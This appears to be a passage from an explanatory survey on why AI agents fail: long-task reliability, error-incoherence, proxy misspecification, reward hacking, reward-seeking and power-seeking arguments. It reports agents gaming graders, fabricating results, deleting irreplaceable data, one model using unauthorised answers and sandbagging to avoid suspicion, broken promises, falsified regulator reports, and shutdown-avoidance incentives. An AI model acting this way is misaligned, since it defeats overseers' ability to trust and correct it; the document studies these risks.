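where *t* is the length of the task and *H* the 50% horizon. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower *k* means that the failure rate declines with length. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task of length 2H, the success rate is then 35% for the agents and 41% for people, not 25%.

The new curve predicts lower success rates on short tasks than the original model does. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the original model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, and a *k* of 0.6 gives 37 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and implies a 99% horizon roughly 20 times longer than his. So nobody knows how long a task current agents can complete with 99% reliability.

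Hamilton's result doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because some tasks are harder for their length than others. As Ord had noted in 2025, averaging over such a mixture produces a declining failure rate even if the rate within each task is constant.

### Recovering from errors

An agent that can correct its mistakes does much better than pᴺ. Wang, Wen and colleagues show this with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never corrects its errors, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without failing for good. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do.

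These numbers are invented, and real agents recover less readily. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics, and had people mark the first mistake in each. After a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this clustering occurs because errors are common throughout hard tasks. But Sinha and colleagues' planted errors show that a mistake can also cause further ones, at least in models that answer without reasoning first.

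Recovery depended heavily on feedback. The software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but had no comparable way to confirm a fix and solved only 19%.

Even highly capable agents often fail to notice and recover from their own errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a test of work across several computer applications, GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of tasks from a clean start. But when the leading agents had to take over their own failed runs without a hint, they noticed at most 37.7% of their errors and left more than 76% of the runs unrecovered. Most of the original failures came from poor high-level decisions that produced no error message. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game,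 found a similar pattern. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they left out steps when nothing prompted them.

### Measuring inconsistency

One way to distinguish confusion from a wrong goal is to run the same task many times. An agent that pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time, and a confused one in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, based a measure on this idea. They start from a standard result in statistics:

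error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where the sums run over all the questions in a set. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is inconsistent.

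Suppose a model answers the same four-option question ten times, and the correct option is A. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0), where every wrong answer has a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2.

| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
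| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In the second row, six of the ten answers are wrong, which gives an error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Its squared distance from the right answer is 0.36 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.48, and the remaining 0.72 is variance. Hägele and colleagues use a related formula based on probabilities for their main multiple-choice results, and they found the same pattern with the version shown here.

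They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. They collected at least 30 samples for each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they prompted the model with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers for each set.

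In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer half was more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget in advance slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but error-incoherence differed much more between naturally short and naturally long answers.

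Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. They then let each network take 2,048 steps by itself. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. This is some evidence that networks learn where to go before they learn to get there reliably. But every training example pointed towards the correct target, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a wrong one.

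Averaging *E* answers from o4-mini on GPQA made variance fall in proportion to 1/*E* and left bias unchanged. In the second row of the table, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and leave bias² at 0.48, so error-incoherence would drop from 0.60 to 0.13. An agent can't average its actions this way if the first attempt has already changed the world.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for badly chosen goals that people did train, and split bias into two parts:

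bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first part of the bias is the average gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what people intended. The second part was negligible in these experiments because the right answers were clear. Hägele and colleagues worry that it would come to dominate if the objective were misspecified, since the variance and the first part of the bias both shrink towards zero as models improve.

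For example, suppose that a model's variance is 0.72 and that a flawed objective adds a bias² of 0.08. The total error is 0.80, and 90% of it is inconsistent. If a better model with the same objective cuts the variance to 0.008, the error falls to 0.088, and 91% of it is now consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. So even if current errors are mostly random, most of the errors that remain in future models could be purposeful.

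### Objections to the measure

Critics objected that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, while a skilled poker player who varies her bluffs would look inconsistent. The measure is also only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a high score is compatible with a small total error. A model with a bias² of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0099 has an error-incoherence of 0.99, but its total error is only 0.01, so it could be extremely effective.

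The measure also compares separate runs, not the steps within a run. If an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of fifty and then skillfully pursues the misreading, the measure counts this as inconsistency. But the agent acts purposefully within that run, and that run alone might do serious damage.

Bias includes plain lack of ability. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon. Those failures are consistent, but nobody takes them as a sign that it was pursuing some other goal. Conversely, an agent that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would show no bias in the tests.

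Another objection was that the main result is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes but give no reason to expect more wrong goals, so the random share of error must rise. But the random share need not rise. For a single pass-or-fail test that a model passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of *p*. If harder tasks simply lowered every pass rate, error-incoherence would fall.

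The link between length and inconsistency is well supported for these models, but its cause is uncertain. Comparing long and short answers to the same question controls for how hard the question is. However, some questions may allow a short plausible argument for only one or two options and a long one for any of them, in which case longer answers would vary more regardless of which model gave them. A model that has become confused may also reason for longer as a result.

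Finally, the measure counts several kinds of failure together. An agent may lose track of an instruction after thousands of words of other work, fail to look up a fact it needed, or give too little weight to a factor it did consider. One critic proposed repeating the instruction just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of the instruction. Giving the agent a chance to ask for information would test whether it failed because it was missing a fact. Failures that remained after both changes would be more likely to reflect a problem with the agent's goals.

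### Where long runs go wrong

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs directly. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, and lengthened tasks by adding steps or combining several tasks into one. Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after only a few added subtasks in web browsing and later in databases.

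An AI judge, checked against a human expert on 40 runs, attributed 72.5% of the failures to how the run unfolded, including bad subplans and earlier errors that the agent built on. It attributed the other 27.5% to limits of the agent itself, such as running out of memory or forgetting a constraint. In one case, an agent told not to modify sensitive system files later ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in the text it was working from.

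Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the main set of runs, the original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of all 95 failures, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the fault. Often an agent made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one, so it continued to work methodically towards something that made no sense. No people checked these annotations directly, but the steps Claude identified were within one step of existing human labels in 59% of comparable runs.

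*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It found that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely. In a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely recovered. These collapses showed no clear link to the model running out of room for text, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers them.

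Chen and colleagues treat goal drift, in which an agent's objective gradually shifts, as a separate problem from loss of accuracy. Goal drift can begin as a memory failure. When an agent condenses its history to save space, the summary may leave out a safety rule that hasn't yet mattered, and the agent then works competently without the rule.

### Accidents and wrong goals

Random errors make harm that requires a long plan less likely. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a plan that needs 100 correct steps will fail 63% of the time, whether it is harmful or useful. But an accident may need only one wrong step. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, all of them unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the test still counted its task as solved.

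Restrictions on irreversible actions would help with accidents like this, and independent checks can too. If three agents each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three have the same wrong goal, they will agree on the wrong decision and the vote will approve it. Many copies of one model, working for different companies, could likewise make the same harmful choice in similar circumstances.

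The disk-space case also shows that the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Deleting the experiment was careless, but it helped the agent finish its task, and the test did not penalize the loss. Rahman and colleagues found other agents that fabricated results instead of computing them. Hägele and colleagues recommend relatively more research on such problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted.

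Making agents more reliable reduces accidents but doesn't correct a badly specified goal. A more reliable agent is more likely to complete any long plan, including one that follows from such a goal.

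## What strong optimization does to a poorly specified goal

Much of what people want is hard to measure, so developers usually give an agent a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for it. Improving the proxy a little usually does some good, but an agent skilled and reliable enough to push it close to its maximum can leave people worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose a town has £10 million a year for its buses. It spends *a* million on running them and *b* million on maintaining them, so a + b = 10. The true value of the service is

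V = ln a + ln b

Because of the logarithms, each extra million spent on either does less good than the one before. The town asks an agent to improve the service but measures only how much the buses run, so the proxy depends on *a* but not *b*.

| Running (a, the proxy) | Maintenance (b) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

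The slope of V is 1/a − 1/(10 − a), which is positive below a = 5 and negative above it. As the agent moves from 2 to 5, the service improves every time the proxy rises, so the town has no warning that the relationship is about to reverse. By a = 8, V has fallen back to its value at a = 2. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 raises the proxy by less than 1% but lowers V by 2.29, about five times the gain from 2 to 5.

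An agent that searches through complete plans has the same problem. Suppose it draws budgets at random, with every split equally likely, and keeps the one with the highest *a*. The true value of the budget it keeps averages 2.61 with two draws, 1.58 with ten, −0.59 with a hundred and −2.88 with a thousand, so the buses get worse as the agent searches more.

### Goodhart's law

The bus budget is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

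The regressional kind is the mildest. Every proxy contains some error, so picking the highest score partly selects for lucky errors. Suppose an employer uses a test in which ability and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve. On average, the top scorer's ability will be half as far above the mean as her score. She is still the best choice on the evidence, and testing more applicants still produces better hires.

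In an extremal failure, the proxy tracks what people want over the ordinary range but not far outside it, as with the buses. A causal failure occurs when someone changes the measurement without changing the thing measured, for instance by warming a thermometer in their hand. In an adversarial failure, other people learn what the measure is and exploit it, like applicants who memorise a leaked test. A wide search makes extremal failures more likely because it reaches situations that nobody had seen when they chose the proxy. A broad scope gives an agent more ways to change the measurement itself.

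### When an incomplete goal must fail

The bus example might be a special case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that the same thing happens quite generally under these assumptions:

- The state of the world consists of *L* attributes that people care about. Their utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state *s* is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum.
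- The proxy counts only *J* of the attributes, with J < L, and rises with each of those.
- The agent changes the world gradually, passes only through possible states, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

If the agent's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher. Losing the missing attributes may do no harm if their minimums are tolerable.

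Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy will do harm. Suppose that for every level of utility *u*, however low, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Then, for any *u*, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy brings utility down to *u* or below, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

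This is because compactness guarantees that, among the states at least as good as *u*, there is one with the highest proxy score. If the agent can still reduce a missing attribute to increase a counted one, it can beat that score, so the proxy's maximum must lie among the states worse than *u*. The compactness condition holds, for example, when U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, the benefit of an attribute relative to its cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and the cost of increasing an attribute never gets close to zero.

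Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If those two each start at 1 and the other two at 7, utility starts at 16. Optimizing the proxy first raises utility to 20, when all four are at 5. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement are each about 7.07, the other two have fallen to zero, and utility is 14.1.

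This loss is modest only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero in this version. Similarly, if the law made the town spend at least £1 million on bus maintenance, the worst outcome would be ln 9, or 2.20, instead of −2.30. The damage from an incomplete goal therefore depends on how far the agent can reduce the things its goal leaves out, which is why the airport assistant needed a more complete goal than the navigation app.

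The theorem describes where optimization ends up but not how quickly it gets there. An agent that stopped at a = 5 would only help the town. The theorem also applies to goals that leave something out completely. If the agent instead maximised ln a + 0.01 ln b, which gives maintenance 1% of its proper weight, it would stop at b ≈ 0.1 and V ≈ −0.02. The loss would then be limited, but the town would still be much worse off than when it started.

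In other cases, a small error in a goal's weights is enough to cause a severe failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines goals that reward a means as well as the end it serves. Suppose an agent receives a reward of M each time it finishes a job and then needs about 1,000 steps before it can finish another, so it averages about M/1,000 per step. If the designer also rewards it with M/20 for every step on which it holds the money needed for the job, the agent receives about 50 times as much reward by keeping the money and never doing the job.

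People can revise an agent's goal over time, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement. At each interval, people build the proxy from the attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources those attributes require. The proof requires the agent to reduce attributes missing from the proxy only when this increases one that is included, and to change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. If the agent might waste resources freely, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The agent also must not hinder people from revising the goal.

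### Two experiments from 2022

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt looked for this reversal in trained agents. They tested nine flawed proxies across four simulated settings, including traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar management. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training time, how finely the agents could control their actions and how accurately they could observe their surroundings. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal.

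In one traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues trained agents to control a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged. Above a certain network size, agents stopped the car on the slip road, because merging would slow down the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never reached its destination. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted a slightly better merge. Pan and colleagues called such abrupt changes phase transitions. They deliberately chose flawed proxies and used small simulated worlds, so the experiments can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

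In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a more gradual decline. Developers of chat models often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chat model to score well with it. Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could collect from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimized a language model against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

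They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, which captures how much the distribution of answers has shifted. One method, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained by trial and reward. The gain in the gold score followed these formulas:

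Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score can keep rising while the gain falls.

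With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-*n* peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall back to zero at d = 5, which takes roughly 200 billion answers, so nobody would reach that point by accident. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started if training continues.

Larger proxy reward models held up better under optimization. When Gao and colleagues optimized a larger language model against the same proxy, it gained less than the smaller one but didn't overoptimize any more. This is some evidence against the idea that a bigger model always exploits a flaw more, although they compared only two sizes. The amount of optimization mattered more than the model's size in Gao's setting, whereas size made the exploit possible in Pan's motorway example.

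### Three places a goal can go wrong

In both experiments the researchers introduced the flawed proxy themselves, but when an agent misbehaves in ordinary use, somebody has to find the flaw in its goal.

The goal people state may be wrong. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved. The town made the same kind of mistake when it asked for its buses to run more.

The training signal can be faulty even when people ask for the right thing, because they may score the results badly. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from rewards given by people watching video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

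A system may learn the wrong goal even if every training example is scored correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it.

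Each fault needs a different repair. A second camera would have helped with the robot hand but not with the coin, whose position the trainers needed to vary. A more carefully worded request would have helped with neither. Hägele and colleagues didn't include wrong learned goals in the part of a model's bias that they attributed to misspecification.

Specification gaming means satisfying a goal as written without achieving the intended result, and researchers often use the term interchangeably with reward hacking. The robot hand is an example of specification gaming, but the agent that ran past the coin is not, because it lost reward by doing so.

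### Reward hacking in recent models

Programming agents have many opportunities for reward hacking. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by a grader, usually a program that runs tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing correct software, and an agent with access to a computer can sometimes influence the tests.

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had reward-hacked in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a larger collection of mostly software tasks. A likely reason is that the model could see the whole scoring program in many of the research tasks.

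The behaviour has persisted in newer models. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, says current AIs "routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks". Its examples include writing the expected answers directly into code, training a model on the data used to test it and playing down problems. It describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent.

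Højmark and colleagues cite two cases from 2026. In METR's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model tested in the same agent set-up. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", which a test suite can't catch by demanding higher scores.

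Models that learn to reward hack in training can also become more misaligned in unrelated situations, as MacDiarmid and others found in 2025 experiments cited by Højmark and colleagues. Telling the models during training that the exploit was acceptable partly prevented this, presumably because it made them less likely to treat the grader's approval as separate from what their developers wanted.

### Whose preferences a model follows

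A model may cheat out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader. Højmark and colleagues studied a more general tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what developers intend, so the researchers had to create conflicts between the grader's rewards and those intentions to tell the models apart.

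Stating a conflict in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. The researchers instead made two copies of each model and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that favoured a certain coding style, such as one way of building lists, and users who favoured the alternative. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. None of the documents showed an AI acting on them. If *f* is the style, G the grader and D the users or another authority, the measure is

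gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. An earlier version that described only one authority failed because models inferred that the others probably liked the same style. A shift towards that style could therefore have been an attempt to please any of them.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

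They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while results for conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

Coding style is harmless, so another experiment tested honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The invented documents described either a grader that favored completing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

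| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had read any of the documents, so its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended heavily on the idea that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

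Models that had learned to cheat on tests also favoured the grader more strongly. Redwood Research had independently trained two such models. On the list-building style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Both results may be right, since the models and their training differed. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and procedure extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either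 that the model doesn't seek reward or that the method needs more adjustment. So reinforcement learning can probably produce reward-seeking, but nobody knows how often it does.

### Which traits training spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in a trait's frequency among the training pressures that cause it, so researchers can measure pressures they had previously argued about in words. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

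A simplified count shows why. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds on one task. A habit that suits this task can help in all 1,000 rounds, and so can working out what the grader wants. If the rounds are instead split evenly across a hundred tasks, a habit that suits only one task can help in just ten rounds, while working out what the grader wants can still help in all 1,000.

*Physics of RL* finds, in a toy mathematical model, that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. A real model can also learn habits that help on many tasks without involving the grader, such as reading instructions carefully, and variety would favor these too.

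Moving the coin around during training removes the habit of running to the right, because that habit no longer reliably earns reward. But a reward-seeker that guesses the grader's preferences correctly earns full reward wherever the coin is, so more variety creates no pressure to remove its strategy. The learned goal also needn't be reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

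### Understanding what people mean

Language models mostly don't take instructions literally, unlike the machines in many older stories about bad goals. If someone asks a model for help getting to the airport by seven, it infers that she doesn't want it to tell her employer she is ill. Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 essay that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes much as people do, and that specifying human values had therefore proved easier than many AI safety researchers expected.

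A model that understands people can fill in much of what they leave unsaid, or ask, which is a good reason to worry less about gaps in stated goals. Such a model can also help to score another model's work. But then its judgement becomes the training signal, and strong optimization will favor work that it wrongly scores highly. The reward models in Gao's experiments were language models trained to reproduce judgements about which answers were better, and with enough optimization the answers still got worse by the standard behind those judgements.

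Barnett's critics replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to act accordingly. Open Philanthropy had drawn the same distinction in 2015, when AI systems understood too little for anyone to test it.

Models can now understand what a user intends. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating on a task matched what the user had intended, it said no all ten times. In an example from the shorter account of Højmark's study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the conflict and returned 4. In one of the broken-promise runs, the model recalled that leadership treated any deception as a failure, reasoned that the grader would check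 whether the tests passed, and broke its promise. The researchers picked these transcripts as striking examples, so they don't show how common such reasoning is, but misunderstanding the request can't explain the model's behavior in them.

Those versions of o3 had received no safety training, which is meant to make a model act on what it understands. Safety training may achieve this, or it may teach a reward-seeking model only that graders reward good behaviour in situations like the ones it was trained on. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, training against deception carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders, which gives preliminary support for the second possibility. Running the contrastive test on one model before and after safety training would help to distinguish the two, at least until models learn to recognise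 the invented documents.

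## How a wrong goal could lead to global catastrophe

If an agent ruins a town's buses by maximising the wrong proxy, the town can switch it off and repair the buses. A wrong goal can cause a global catastrophe only if the agent does damage on a far larger scale and nobody can stop the agent in time or repair the damage afterwards.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that manages a factory and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is far more capable than people, and it turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Limiting the target might not help, because an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly and might keep gathering resources to check. In another of his examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent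 grins.

The argument behind these stories has six steps, and it fails if any one of them is false.

| Step | In the paperclip story | Does it need broad scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Only paperclips count | No |
| Long horizon | Paperclips made in a century count too | No |
| Incentive to gain resources and avoid correction | More metal makes more paperclips, and a shutdown ends production | Partly: the agent has to consider actions outside its task |
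| Ability | The AI defeats everyone who opposes it | Yes: this takes skill in several fields |
| Access | It can reach money, computers and machinery beyond the factory | Yes |
| No recovery | Nobody can stop it or rebuild afterwards | Usually: people can more easily isolate a system that works in one field |

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument differently. He asked whether, by 2070, people will be able to build powerful agents and have strong reasons to, and whether safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He then asked whether some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people, whether this will grow until humanity has lost all control, and whether that loss would be an existential catastrophe. In 2022 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, according to Bales, D'Alessandro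 and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They found little consensus among researchers. A few consider human extinction the default outcome, and others doubt that the risk is large enough to deserve much attention.

Modest disagreements about each step can produce such large differences because the probabilities multiply. As an illustration, if each of six steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier steps hold, the whole chain has a 26% chance. At 50% each, the chance is under 2%.

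### What a longer horizon changes

Suppose that gaining control of a second factory costs an agent 10 units of its score now and adds 1 unit at every later step. Many agents discount the future, so that a unit received *k* steps from now counts as γᵏ, where γ is the weight on each next step. The second factory is then worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

The agent gains by taking control of the factory if the sum γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 10. At γ = 0.9 the sum is 9, so the agent leaves the factory alone. At γ = 0.99 the sum is 99, almost ten times the threshold, so the agent takes control. Both agents have the same goal and the same options, but the second gives far more weight to later rewards. A unit of reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 60% at γ = 0.99.

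A deadline can have the same effect as discounting. An agent that ignores everything after the next ten steps can gain at most 10 from the factory, which only covers the cost.

Whether an attempt is worthwhile also depends on the agent's chance of success. With γ = 0.99, an agent that loses only the initial 10 when it fails needs a success rate of about 10%. If it already earns 1 unit per step and its operators will switch it off after a failure, it needs a success rate of about 55%. So an agent with a wrong goal may have good reason to behave while it is weak and closely supervised, and lose that reason as it becomes more capable.

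An agent can also be short-sighted because it can't calculate far ahead, even if it gives the distant future full weight. The AI researcher Alexander Turner (username TurnTrout) distinguishes this from discounting and agrees that gaining power is a good heuristic for such an agent. Similarly, a chess player who can't see a forced win captures pieces, since extra pieces help in most positions. Limited foresight is therefore a weaker reason than a low γ to expect that an agent won't seek power.

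### Means that serve many goals

Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The usual candidates are staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. For example, Bales et al. point out that an AI that proves theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers.

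Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an extreme case in which an agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet, and everyone on it, into computing equipment.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to predict a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as money, would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. The strongest is that they will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a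 state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

Whether an AI would have similar scruples depends on its goal. If the goal leaves out people's freedom altogether, the agent has nothing to weigh against what it gains by taking that freedom away. Giving freedom even a little weight might prevent extinction, though it might not leave people much. In the bus example, an agent that gave maintenance 1% of its proper weight spent about 1% of the budget on it.

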